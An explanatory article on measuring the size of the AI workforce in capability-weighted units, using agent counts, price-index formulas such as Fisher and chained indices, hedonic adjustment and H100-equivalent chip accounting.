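# Measuring the size of the AI workforce in capability-weighted units

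## What a count of AI systems does and does not tell you

The AI workforce is the body of AI systems doing work at a given time. Companies and forecasters usually give its size as a plain count of agents, "digital workers" or chips. Measuring it in capability-weighted units means adjusting that count for how much each system can do, much as a labour economist may give an hour of an experienced surgeon's work more weight than an hour of a first-year student's. AI systems improve fast enough that this adjustment can change whether the workforce appears to have grown or shrunk over a year.

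### Models, instances and agents

A model is a very large set of numbers, plus the software that uses them to turn input into output. Developers set those numbers through training, in which a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both need specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). The largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of them. A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

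An instance is one running session of a model. Two people who put questions to Claude, Anthropic's model family, at the same moment are using two instances, quite possibly on the same chips. An agent is an instance that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person prompting each step. This is a working definition. Others exist, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, does not adopt any one of them. Agents can also direct other agents. When Anthropic sorted coding sessions by purpose, one category was orchestrating other agents, so a count of sessions and a count of agents can differ for the same work.

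The number of instances can change quickly, because a company can add one by copying a file or opening a new session on a copy already in memory, whereas a hospital that wants another surgeon waits years. The maximum depends on how many chips are available, how much memory they have, and how much of that capacity each instance uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company owns 1,000 chips and each can run 20 instances of its largest model. It can then run at most 20,000 instances. If it switches to a model a tenth as demanding, the maximum rises to 200,000, with the same chips and still only one model. It can also move chips from training to inference. Estimates for a future system vary even more, because they depend on whether one assumes it will run only on the chips that trained it or on most of the chips in the world.

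Successive AI models differ in capability, even though copies of any one model are alike. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data from a scientific paper and must rerun the analysis and reproduce the findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between systems. A thousand agents from the end of that period could do this kind of task far more reliably than a thousand from the start, but a count would be the same for both.

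### Two counts in circulation

Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that during August its main internal platform was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at any given moment, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* has nearly the same wording, with "most-used" for "main". Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as over 30,000 agents "at the company". It omits the platform, the only detail suggesting that the total across Anthropic may be higher.

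None of the three accounts defines an agent. Anthropic said that a monitor screens every action its agents take before they carry it out, and that it examined more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of those came from the 30,000 agents, each made around 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. The agents counted are therefore sessions that take actions fairly often. The count leaves out agents on other internal platforms, agents doing sales or legal work, and every agent that Anthropic's customers run. It also does not break agents down by model or separate busy agents from idle ones.

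The other number is much larger and vaguer. News items and slide decks that promise 900 billion AI agents by 2035 are repeating a projection from *Intelligent World 2035*, a report by Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips. In the release that announced the report, Huawei (2025) listed ten "megatrends", the ninth of which has nine billion people connected to 900 billion agents, or a hundred agents per person. The release contains no definition of an agent and no method of counting. It describes agents as "decision-making partners", but also has them driving the small service nodes that Huawei expects to replace mobile apps, so a program that runs for half a second to check a train time could count. It is also unclear whether all 900 billion would be running at once or would merely be installed and idle, like most apps on a phone. On a web page for a later edition of *Intelligent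 World 2035*, Huawei forecasts a 100,000-fold surge in token consumption and attributes more than 90% of traffic to agents. Someone could one day measure those quantities, but they do not help to interpret the 900 billion.

Huawei's number is thirty million times Anthropic's, but that ratio doesn't measure anything. Anthropic's number is a snapshot of sessions running on one platform, while Huawei's is a projection of connections worldwide, and the two may use "agent" to mean very different things.

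### Capacity, running agents, hours and output

Much of the confusion comes from headlines that slide between four quantities.

Capacity is the number of agents that the available chips could run, whether or not anyone uses them. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session. It estimates that the same projected hardware could run either tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models or billions on cheaper ones.

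Running agents are those in session at a given moment, and Anthropic's figure of 30,000 appears to count these. Agent-hours are the total time agents run over a period. Output is the work agents produce, such as code, contracts and answers, including work nobody wanted.

Anthropic shows how these measures can differ, because it has published something on three of the four. Thirty thousand agents running around the clock work about 5 million hours a week. The company employs over 3,500 people, according to Inc. Russia, and if each works 40 hours a week, the staff work about 140,000 hours. That is a ratio of 36 agent-hours to 1 human hour. But Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, compared hours inside the company and found a ratio of 6 to 1 for the same month, August.

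Part of the gap arises because the 6 to 1 ratio covers only interactive agents, which employees direct, and leaves out autonomous ones. Waiting probably accounts for much of the rest. Claude spends around 80% of interactive session time waiting for a human to reply, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, which reports on the same study. A Russian news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), explains that the hours in the ratio are time spent on computation and tool use, which would exclude the waiting. Reducing 36 by 80% gives about 7, close to the 6 in the ratio. The match may well be luck, since autonomous agents do not wait for people in the same way and some of the 30,000 are presumably autonomous. But the calculation does show that a count of running agents can overstate the number working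 by a factor of five, even when the count is accurate.

A count of AI systems is an even weaker guide to output. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives the study's figures for December 2025 to May 2026. Code commits (saved changes to a program) per engineer rose about 5.1 times, contracts per legal employee 3.1 times, deals per salesperson 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter 1.4 times. By August, agents in the research organisations were working 19 hours for every hour worked by a human. The two sets of figures cover different periods, so dividing one by the other would be misleading, but they give no reason to think that output rises in step with agent-hours. The gains also vary widely between jobs.

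These are also counts and have the usual problems. A commit can be one corrected comma or a month's work, and more code is not necessarily better code. The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and the amount of code rose sharply after adoption. This comparison is better evidence than a company-wide average, but it is not an experiment, because Anthropic was growing and reorganising at the same time. It is also weak evidence of the code's value. Wilmers and colleagues report that even a non-technical employee would need half the work week to read everything their agents produce, so some of it probably goes unread.

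An agent-hour is also not equivalent to a worker-hour. In November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that it had tested six models on real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch applies to its employees.

### The general form

Every attempt to make such counts comparable over time comes down to one sum:

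$$W = \sum_{g} N_g \times w_g$$

W is the weighted size of the workforce, and g is a generation, meaning models of about the same date and ability. N_g is the number of units of that generation, and w_g is its capability weight, which is how many units of a chosen reference generation one of its units counts for. The reference generation has a weight of 1 by definition. The large sigma means adding up the product of N_g and w_g for every generation.

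An imaginary company replaces some of its older agents with newer ones. The older generation is the reference, and the last three columns use different weights for the newer one.

| | Older agents | Newer agents | Raw count | Weight 4 | Weight 2 | Weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 17,500 |
| Year 2 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 36,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 |

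The raw count falls by a fifth. If a newer agent is worth four older ones, the workforce grew by a fifth. If it is worth two, the workforce stayed the same size, and if it is worth one and a half, the workforce shrank. The company's records are enough to fill in the first three columns, but not to determine which of the last three is correct.

N can stand for capacity, running agents or agent-hours, as long as it stands for the same thing in both years. It should not stand for output, because the weight already stands in for output per unit, which people mostly cannot observe. If they could measure output directly, in units that kept their meaning from year to year, they would not need weights. The weighted sum also assumes that four older agents can replace one newer agent with a weight of 4. That assumption fails for any task that the older model cannot do however many copies attempt it.

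Weights also depend on the question. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, asks how many AI systems might be candidates for moral consideration. He scores each system from 1 to 3 on five traits, including stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, then adds up the scores, squares the total and divides by 225, the highest possible square. A system with a total of 10 gets a weight of 44%, and one with a total of 7 gets 22%. A very productive coding agent with little personality could score low on this scale and high on any measure of work done. The count also depends on what Shiller treats as a unit. One model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred virtual friends, and he counts the friends, as users would, rather than the hardware.

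The formula is simple, but its two inputs are hard to estimate. To estimate N, we have to work out how many agents a stock of chips can run, and chips of different generations differ in power. To estimate w, we have to quantify how much better one generation of AI systems is than another, using costs, computing or benchmark results. The answer can change with the choice of reference generation, just as a price index can change with its base year.

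### Who uses the numbers

Forecasters of economic growth want to know how much labour AI could add. The essay *Counting AGIs* compares the arrival of a hundred million copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do broadly what people can, to a doubling of the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. The comparison holds only if each copy is as productive as a typical American worker, which means a capability weight of 1, measured in people. Li and Bye use their count to ask how much revenue the agents would have to earn to justify the cost of the chips.

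Forecasters of automated AI research need a similar input, because AI that speeds up the work of building AI could shorten every other timeline. OpenAI says that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, but estimates of how much this speeds up the field differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress in this way would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough, and that a fortyfold speedup would far more than double the pace. Because these estimates are so far apart, even a good count of agents would leave the forecast almost as uncertain as before.

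Labour economists care about which jobs AI agents affect. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* compares an estimate of what language models could do with records of what people use Claude for. By that estimate, models could be used in 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. Actual use is measured separately, and here again it is easy to confuse capacity with work done.

Huawei released its 2035 projection together with an index comparing national digital economies, whose indicators include computing and storage capacity. To compare companies, analysts often fall back on spending. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, with Anthropic at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Invoices document spending, but it is hard to compare across years because a dollar bought different chips in 2026 than in 2023,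 and those chips ran different models.

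## Choosing the unit and the reference generation

Comparing the AI workforce across several years requires a unit that holds something fixed while the technology changes. The six units in common use differ in what they hold fixed.

A chip-equivalent is a quantity of hardware, usually expressed in units of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, converts the processing performance of all AI-relevant chips into these H100-equivalents. Reference-model equivalents are instances of the model chosen to have a weight of 1, and agent-hours are total running time. A human-equivalent worker is enough AI capacity to match one full-time person on tasks that AI can do. Effective compute is the number of computing operations multiplied by how much more efficiently algorithms use them than in a reference year. Constant-performance dollars adjust spending for what it buys. If the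 lowest cost of completing a fixed task falls from $10 to $2, $1 million spent at the later date counts as $5 million at the earlier one.

| Unit | What it holds fixed | Question it answers | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-equivalents | The computing performance of one chip | How much hardware is there? | Models become cheaper to run, or better, on the same chips |
| Reference-model equivalents | The abilities of one model | How many copies of the old model would match this fleet? | The mix of work changes between generations |
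| Agent-hours | An hour of running time | How much agent activity is there to supervise or pay for? | Agents wait, or one generation does more per hour than another |
| Human-equivalent workers | One person's output on a stated set of tasks | How many people would the same work take? | Readers apply the figure to whole jobs, including tasks AI cannot do |
| Effective compute | The algorithms of a reference year | How far have hardware and algorithms together advanced training? | Better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones |
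| Constant-performance dollars | A fixed score or a finished task | How much work of a known standard does a budget buy? | Buyers have moved on to work above that standard |

The choice of unit affects growth rates even for hardware alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's fleet at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, an increase of nine or ten times. Measured in H100-equivalents, the same fleet grew roughly 17 times, from 103,000 to 1.7 million, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI also estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, rose about 65% when counted in chips and doubled when counted in H100-equivalents.

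Counts of human-equivalent workers vary even more with the conversion used. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from an estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. That is equivalent to 80 million workers if one GPT-5 token equals one token of human thought, but 2.4 to 24 million if the conversion uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for an hour-long software task.

### Two models and two weights

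Reference-model equivalents fit most directly into the weighted sum, but a pair of models rarely has just one weight.

Suppose that in an hour, an instance of model A can complete 10 routine tasks or 0.1 of a hard task, while an instance of the newer model B can complete 30 routine tasks or 3 hard ones. B is therefore 3 times as fast as A at routine work and 30 times as fast at hard work. A spends 90% of its time on routine work, and B spends 40%, because its owners have found better uses for it. Any sensible weight for B relative to A lies between 3 and 30, depending on the mix of work.

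With A's mix, A completes 0.9 × 10 = 9 routine tasks and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of a hard task in one hour. The next step is to calculate how long B would need for the same work.

$$\frac{9}{30} + \frac{0.01}{3} = 0.3 + 0.0033 = 0.3033 \text{ hours}$$

One B-hour therefore does the work of 1 / 0.3033 = 3.3 A-hours.

Now take B's mix. In one hour, B completes 0.4 × 30 = 12 routine tasks and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 hard tasks. A would need

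$$\frac{12}{10} + \frac{1.8}{0.1} = 1.2 + 18 = 19.2 \text{ hours}$$

so the weight is 19.2. The geometric mean of the two, √(3.297 × 19.2), is 8.0.

Suppose a company has 100,000 instances of A in one year, and 60,000 of A plus 90,000 of B in the next.

| Weight of one B | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw count) | 100,000 | 60,000 + 90,000 = 150,000 | 1.5 times |
| 3.3 (A's mix) | 100,000 | 60,000 + 90,000 × 3.297 = 356,700 | 3.6 times |
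| 19.2 (B's mix) | 100,000 | 60,000 + 90,000 × 19.2 = 1,788,000 | 17.9 times |
| 8.0 (geometric mean) | 100,000 | 60,000 + 90,000 × 7.956 = 776,000 | 7.8 times |

All of this arithmetic is correct. If the company put every B on A's old mix of work, it would get 3.6 times as much done as in the first year. To reproduce the fleet's second-year work using only A, it would need 17.9 times as many instances as it started with. The 7.8 is a compromise and does not describe any fleet the company could assemble.

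The larger weight is also more sensitive to measurement error. Of its 19.2 hours, 18 are time A would spend on hard tasks, which it seldom attempts and on which there may be little data. If A's true rate on hard tasks were 0.05 an hour instead of 0.1, the weight at B's mix would rise to 37.2, while the weight at A's mix would still be 3.3.

Counting completed tasks does not solve this problem. A completes 9.01 tasks an hour and B completes 13.8, so B's weight would be 1.5, which is lower than its advantage on either kind of work. The weight is low because counting tasks, like counting commits, treats routine and hard tasks as equal. Even "routine" and "hard" are crude categories, and dividing the tasks more finely would change the weights again.

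### Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher

Price statisticians face this problem every month. Households buy a different basket of goods as prices change, so the measured rate of inflation depends on whose basket the statistician prices. Diewert (2023), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, sets out the standard formulas. A Laspeyres index takes the old basket and divides its cost at new prices by its cost at old prices. A Paasche index does the same with the new basket. With p for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the two periods:

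$$P_L = \frac{\sum p_1 q_0}{\sum p_0 q_0} \qquad P_P = \frac{\sum p_1 q_1}{\sum p_0 q_1} \qquad P_F = \sqrt{P_L \times P_P}$$

The third formula is the Fisher index. To apply them to the two models, treat the hours a task takes as its price. The Laspeyres index is then 0.303, the Paasche index 0.052 and the Fisher index 0.126, and dividing 1 by each gives back the weights 3.3, 19.2 and 8.0. (Anyone who computes an index of quantities instead will find the labels reversed, with 19.2 as the Laspeyres figure.)

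Diewert argues for averaging because both baskets are equally representative. *The Ottawa Group after 30 Years*, a history of an international group of price statisticians, names the arithmetic mean as the older alternative to the geometric mean, but the arithmetic mean gives different answers depending on which model is the reference. With A as the reference, the arithmetic mean of 3.3 and 19.2 makes one B worth 11.2 A. With B as the reference, one A is worth 0.178 B, which makes one B worth 5.6 A. The geometric mean gives 8.0 A either way, so the choice of reference doesn't matter when there are only two models.

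Researchers have recently applied the same theory to AI and productivity. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI from the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and argues that the true gain in value lies between the two. In one of its examples, AI makes a programming task five times faster but doesn't speed up writing documents. The gain is 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones and 124% in value. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this for someone who divides their time to get the most value from it and for whom doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. A company that gives hard tasks to B because B is new and exciting does not meet the first condition, so the true gain could fall outside the range of 3.3 to 19.2.

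If the conditions do hold, the change in the mix contains more information. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows that time shares from before and after a speed-up reveal how readily one kind of work substitutes for another, and hence the gain. In the example, B is 3 times as fast as A at everything and a further 10 times as fast at hard work. The ratio of hard to routine time rises from 1:9 to 3:2, which is 13.5-fold. Cunningham's model has a constant elasticity of substitution, ε, which means that

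$$10^{\,\varepsilon - 1} = 13.5, \quad \text{so } \varepsilon = 2.13$$

$$w = 3 \times (0.9 + 0.1 \times 13.5)^{1/1.13} = 6.1$$

The choice of averaging formula hardly matters for ordinary consumer prices. Diewert notes that the Fisher, Törnqvist and Walsh indices, which have equally good credentials in economic theory, approximate each other well when prices and quantities do not vary too much. In this example they differ substantially. The Fisher index gives 8.0. The Törnqvist index, which weights each task's speed-up by its average share of time, gives 3^0.65 × 30^0.35 = 6.7. The Walsh index, which uses a basket halfway between the old and new ones, gives 6.1. Statisticians designed these formulas for prices that move by a few percent, but here the time needed for a hard task falls by 97%. Publishing the weight as "8.0" would therefore imply more precision than the method can support.

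### Chaining through the models in between

The gap between 3.3 and 19.2 is wide partly because A and B are far apart. Suppose a model M between them completes 20 routine or 0.6 hard tasks an hour and spends 70% of its time on routine work. One can then compare M with A and B with M, and multiply the two results, instead of comparing B with A directly.

| Comparison | Older model's mix | Newer model's mix | Geometric mean |
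|---|---|---|---|
| M against A | 2.14 | 3.20 | 2.62 |
| B against M | 1.90 | 3.60 | 2.61 |
| B against A, chained | 4.1 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| B against A, direct | 3.3 | 19.2 | 8.0 |

Chaining shrinks the range a good deal. It also avoids testing today's work on a model nobody runs any more, because each link needs only two generations that were in use at about the same time.

Price statisticians like chaining for similar reasons. *The Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indexes* (Diewert, 2021) recounts why the 2004 edition of the *Consumer Price Index Manual*, the international handbook for statistical offices, recommended it. Neighbouring months have more products in common than distant ones, and in many economies 2 or 3 percent of price quotes disappear every month, so a fixed basket soon becomes outdated. But the manual underestimated chain drift, a side effect in which the index fails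 to return to its starting point when prices do.

A chained count of AI agents could drift badly. Suppose a company replaces 100,000 instances of A with 100,000 of B, finds a security flaw in B, and goes back to 100,000 of A. If we use the outgoing model's mix each time, the first switch multiplies the count by 3.3 and the second divides it by 19.2, so the count ends at about 17,000 although the company is running the same fleet as at the start. With the incoming model's mix, it ends at about 582,000. The Fisher weight multiplies the count by 8.0 and then divides it by 8.0, which returns it to 100,000.

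Even a chained Fisher index can drift when buyers take time to adjust. In Diewert's example, based on Dutch supermarket data, a product goes on sale at half price and the number sold jumps from 10 to 5,000. Shoppers have stocked up, so only 1 sells the next month, at full price, before sales return to 10. Prices and quantities are back where they began, but the chained Laspeyres index is up 87% and the chained Fisher index is down 2%. A company that worked through a backlog of tasks while computing was on promotion would produce a similar pattern.

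In *“Chain drift” in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (2021), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found only small drift in its official chained index between 1999 and 2017. Where drift is a concern, statisticians increasingly use multilateral indices, which compare every period with every other. One version uses each period as the base in turn and takes the geometric mean of the results. For A, M and B this gives B a weight of 7.6, between the direct and chained figures. But a new generation changes the weights of the old ones, so a forecaster would have to revise published history with each release or recalculate only over a moving window of recent periods, as the Australian Bureau of Statistics does with some prices.

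Effective compute also depends on the choice of reference. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models of two designs: the LSTM, which was common before 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy standard of prediction and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so no single number describes how much better the transformer is. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the same series of models can appear to improve exponentially against one baseline and not at all against another. The usual formula for effective compute multiplies training compute by one number for the quality of algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this formula because most past improvements have helped large training runs more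 than small ones.

### Goods that did not exist before

A Paasche index requires the old price of every item in the new basket, but some items had no old price. Diewert (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, counts this lack of matching and chain drift as the two main problems with scanner data from shops. Similarly, if model A could not do hard tasks at all, the weight at B's mix of tasks would be infinite.

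Economists usually replace the missing price with a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product. For an agent, the equivalent is the number of hours beyond which nobody would have bothered with the task. This limit is usually far less than the time the old model would have taken, so using the full time can greatly inflate the weight.

Cunningham compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Judged by their old spending, someone who bought no gold before seems to gain nothing. If they now spend 1% of their income on gold trinkets, then judged by their new spending their income has doubled, because the trinkets would once have cost a full year's pay. Neither answer is believable. METR calls the AI version "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill give the example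 of personal apps that one of them builds with an AI coding agent and that would once have taken months. He had built almost none before, which suggests that he did not value them highly. For the same reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of people who use AI at work.

A fleet of agents probably does a lot of this kind of work, and its owner has an incentive to count all of it as the number of hours the old model would have needed.

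### What computer prices and labour statistics have to offer

Computers were the first product to give price statisticians this trouble on a large scale. Suppose a computer sells for $1,000 in two successive years, and in the second year a machine twice as fast appears at $1,050. An index that follows the price of each model, called a matched-model index, shows no inflation, because the only computer on sale in both years cost the same. But suppose buyers in the first year paid 60% more for double the speed. At first-year prices the new machine would have cost $1,600, so at $1,050 it is 34% cheaper. Hedonic adjustment measures this drop by estimating from market prices what buyers pay for each characteristic, and then comparing prices with the characteristics held constant.

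The new computer would count as 1.6 old ones here, although it is twice as fast. A hedonic weight measures what people will pay, and that need not rise in proportion to a technical specification.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applies the method to AI models, with a capability score estimated from benchmark results in place of clock speed and memory. The central equation is

$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

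where p is the posted price per token of listing e in month t, θ is the capability of the model on sale, and ε is whatever the rest leaves unexplained. The coefficient β is the premium that buyers pay for capability, and δ is the month's price level at constant capability. On this measure prices fell about 40% a year, against 7% on a matched-model index, because new models arrived at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Microprocessors went through something similar. The official index understated their fall in price once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips.

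Zhu's regression also yields a capability weight. If B scores higher than A, the weight is e raised to the power of β times the difference in their scores. But β varies with the period and the benchmarks used. In Zhu's earliest 13-month window, a model one standard deviation more capable than another sold for about 3.5 times as much per token, and in the latest window for 1.9 times as much. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks that models might have seen in training, the premium rose over time instead of falling, from 1.3 to 1.6 times, even though the ranking of the models was almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998. The weight depends on the distances between models, and two capability scales can differ greatly on those distances even when they agree on the order. Statisticians measuring computers had an easier task, because they could use published specifications such as memory.

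Labour statisticians also adjust for quality. In its productivity accounts, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts hours worked by characteristics such as age and education and weights the growth of each group's hours by its share of total pay. Suppose a firm uses 100 hours of junior labour at $20 and 50 hours of senior labour at $60, then doubles the senior hours. Total hours rise by 33%. The seniors' share of total pay rises from 60% to 75%, averaging 67.5%, so quality-adjusted labour input is multiplied by 2^0.675, a rise of 60%.

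This is the closest existing statistic to a capability-weighted AI workforce. Its method of weighting different kinds of labour and adding them up carries over, but its weights don't, because they assume that an employer who pays a senior worker three times as much gets roughly three times as much value. AI developers often sell a better model at nearly the price of the one it replaces, so pay-based weights would treat an hour of each as about equal. Categories of human workers also last for decades, while a generation of AI models may be gone in a year or two, so the categories themselves need chaining.

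### A rule for choosing

Before picking a unit, an analyst can fill in the blanks in "How many ___ would it take to ___?" The first blank is the unit, and the second is the work, which determines the mix.

A team that monitors agents for misbehaviour would ask how many reviewers it needs to check what the agents do. A more capable agent's actions take at least as long to review as a less capable one's, so the team needs agent-hours or a raw count, with no capability weight. A utility planning power supply needs gigawatts or chips. A manager deciding whether to retire A and keep doing the same work should calculate B's weight using A's mix of tasks. An economist asking how many people could do what AI systems do today needs human-equivalent workers at the current mix of tasks, with Cadillac tasks reported separately.

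No single mix is right for measuring growth over several years. The best option is a Fisher index chained through the generations in between, published with the figures from both mixes, such as the 4.1 and 11.5 for A, M and B.

The reference should be a model that has plenty of data on the work in question and that people can still run, because somebody will have to test it again. A human reference can also become unavailable. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests measuring AI in hours of a 2022 engineer working without AI, but notes that people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI, so fresh data are hard to collect.

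Anyone who cannot complete the sentence should publish the raw count for each model, with dates and the share of time spent on each kind of work. Readers with a specific question can then apply their own weights.

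## Converting different chips into one unit

Any large stock of AI chips mixes generations and makers, so a plain count of chips has the same defect as a plain count of agents. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent. The analyst counts the chips of each type, removes those no longer in service, multiplies each type by its performance relative to an Nvidia H100, and adds up the results:

$$H = \sum_{i} n_i \times s_i \times \frac{P_i}{P_{\text{H100}}}$$

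Here n_i is the number of chips of type i ever bought, s_i is the share still running, and P_i is the chip's performance on a chosen measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main public database of such estimates, uses the H100 as its reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its performance measure is peak 8-bit operations per second.

Suppose a company bought 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, and has since scrapped half of them. It also runs 20,000 H100s, 10,000 H20s (a version that Nvidia slowed down for sale in China), 10,000 GB300s (Nvidia's Blackwell generation) and 10,000 of Google's TPU v7. The makers' data sheets list peak 8-bit speeds, in trillions of operations per second, of 624 for the A100, 1,979 for the H100, 296 for the H20, 5,000 for the GB300 and 4,614 for the TPU v7. Dividing each speed by the H100's 1,979 gives the chip's weight.

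$$5{,}000 \times 0.32 + 20{,}000 \times 1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.15 + 10{,}000 \times 2.53 + 10{,}000 \times 2.33 = 71{,}700$$

The 55,000 chips in service therefore amount to 71,700 H100-equivalents. Scrapping 5,000 A100s removed 8% of the chips the company had bought but only 2% of its computing performance, because an A100 is less than a third as fast as an H100.

### One chip, several weights

Peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Halving the length of the numbers makes them less precise but usually doubles how many the chip can process per second. Speed is only one of a chip's limits. Memory capacity limits how large a model it can hold and how many sessions it can keep open. Memory bandwidth determines how fast it can fetch stored data, and the links between chips determine how well a group of them can share one model.

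The same data sheets give the following weights for the company's chips. The 4-bit column uses 8-bit speed for chips without a 4-bit floating-point format.

| Chip | In service | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| H100 | 20,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
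| GB300 | 10,000 | 2.53 | 7.58 | 3.60 | 2.39 | 2.00 |
| TPU v7 | 10,000 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| Whole stock, in H100-equivalents | 55,000 chips | 71,700 | 122,200 | 97,000 | 80,900 | 66,700 |

The total ranges from 67,000 to 122,000 for the same hardware. A 16-bit column would be identical to the 8-bit one.

The H20's value in H100s varies most, in relative terms, with the measure used. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to about a seventh of the H100's but gave it more memory. Analysts cited by Epoch AI think Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Those chips count as 150,000 H100s by speed and 1.2 million by memory, so the choice of measure could change a comparison of Chinese and American computing capacity a good deal.

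For the GB300, the choice of number format matters as much as the choice between speed and memory. Epoch AI says the format rarely affects the ratios between chips, since halving the length of the numbers usually doubles every chip's speed. The GB300 is an exception because its speed triples from 8 bits to 4. In a study of chip costs, Epoch AI uses a compromise called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers. By that measure a GB300 is worth 3.8 H100s, so a weight based on arithmetic speed alone could reasonably be 2.5, 3.8 or 7.6.

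Measured results can help to choose between 8-bit and 4-bit speed as the yardstick. The GB200, the model before the GB300, has the same 8-bit speed but only two-thirds of the 4-bit speed, so a GB300 should be worth 1.0 GB200s by 8-bit speed and 1.5 by 4-bit speed. Nvidia publishes a table of results for both chips from MLPerf, an industry benchmark of how fast systems run models. Dividing each system's output by its number of chips gives the GB300 1.2 to 1.4 times the GB200's output on four models. Neither ratio of peak speeds matches these results, but the 4-bit ratio is closer for three of the four models.

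### Counting the world's chips from company accounts

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives the best-known total for global capacity, more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to January 8, 2026, and says the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts.

Chip makers seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from financial figures. For Nvidia, it starts with the AI computing revenue the company reports each quarter, which totaled $111 billion for February to October 2025. It splits this revenue between chip models using executives' comments on earnings calls, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. The prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by executives. Epoch AI's estimate for a GB200 ranges from $33,000 to $42,000.

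The estimate is sensitive to how revenue is split between chip generations, because a dollar buys more performance in a newer chip. If Epoch AI wrongly assigned $10 billion of GB200 revenue to H100s at $26,000 each, it would count 385,000 H100-equivalents. At $37,000 each, that revenue would really represent 270,000 GB200s, worth about 680,000 H100-equivalents, so the error would overstate the number of chips but understate their combined performance.

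Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so his second figure means 3 million chips in the usual sense. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The raw totals differ by only 2%, with 6.84 million for Epoch AI and 7 million for Huang. Counting each Blackwell as 2.53 H100s widens the gap to 8%, with 10.7 million and 11.6 million H100-equivalents. That is still a small error for an estimate built from revenue and press reports, and it suggests that the Nvidia part of the database is sound.

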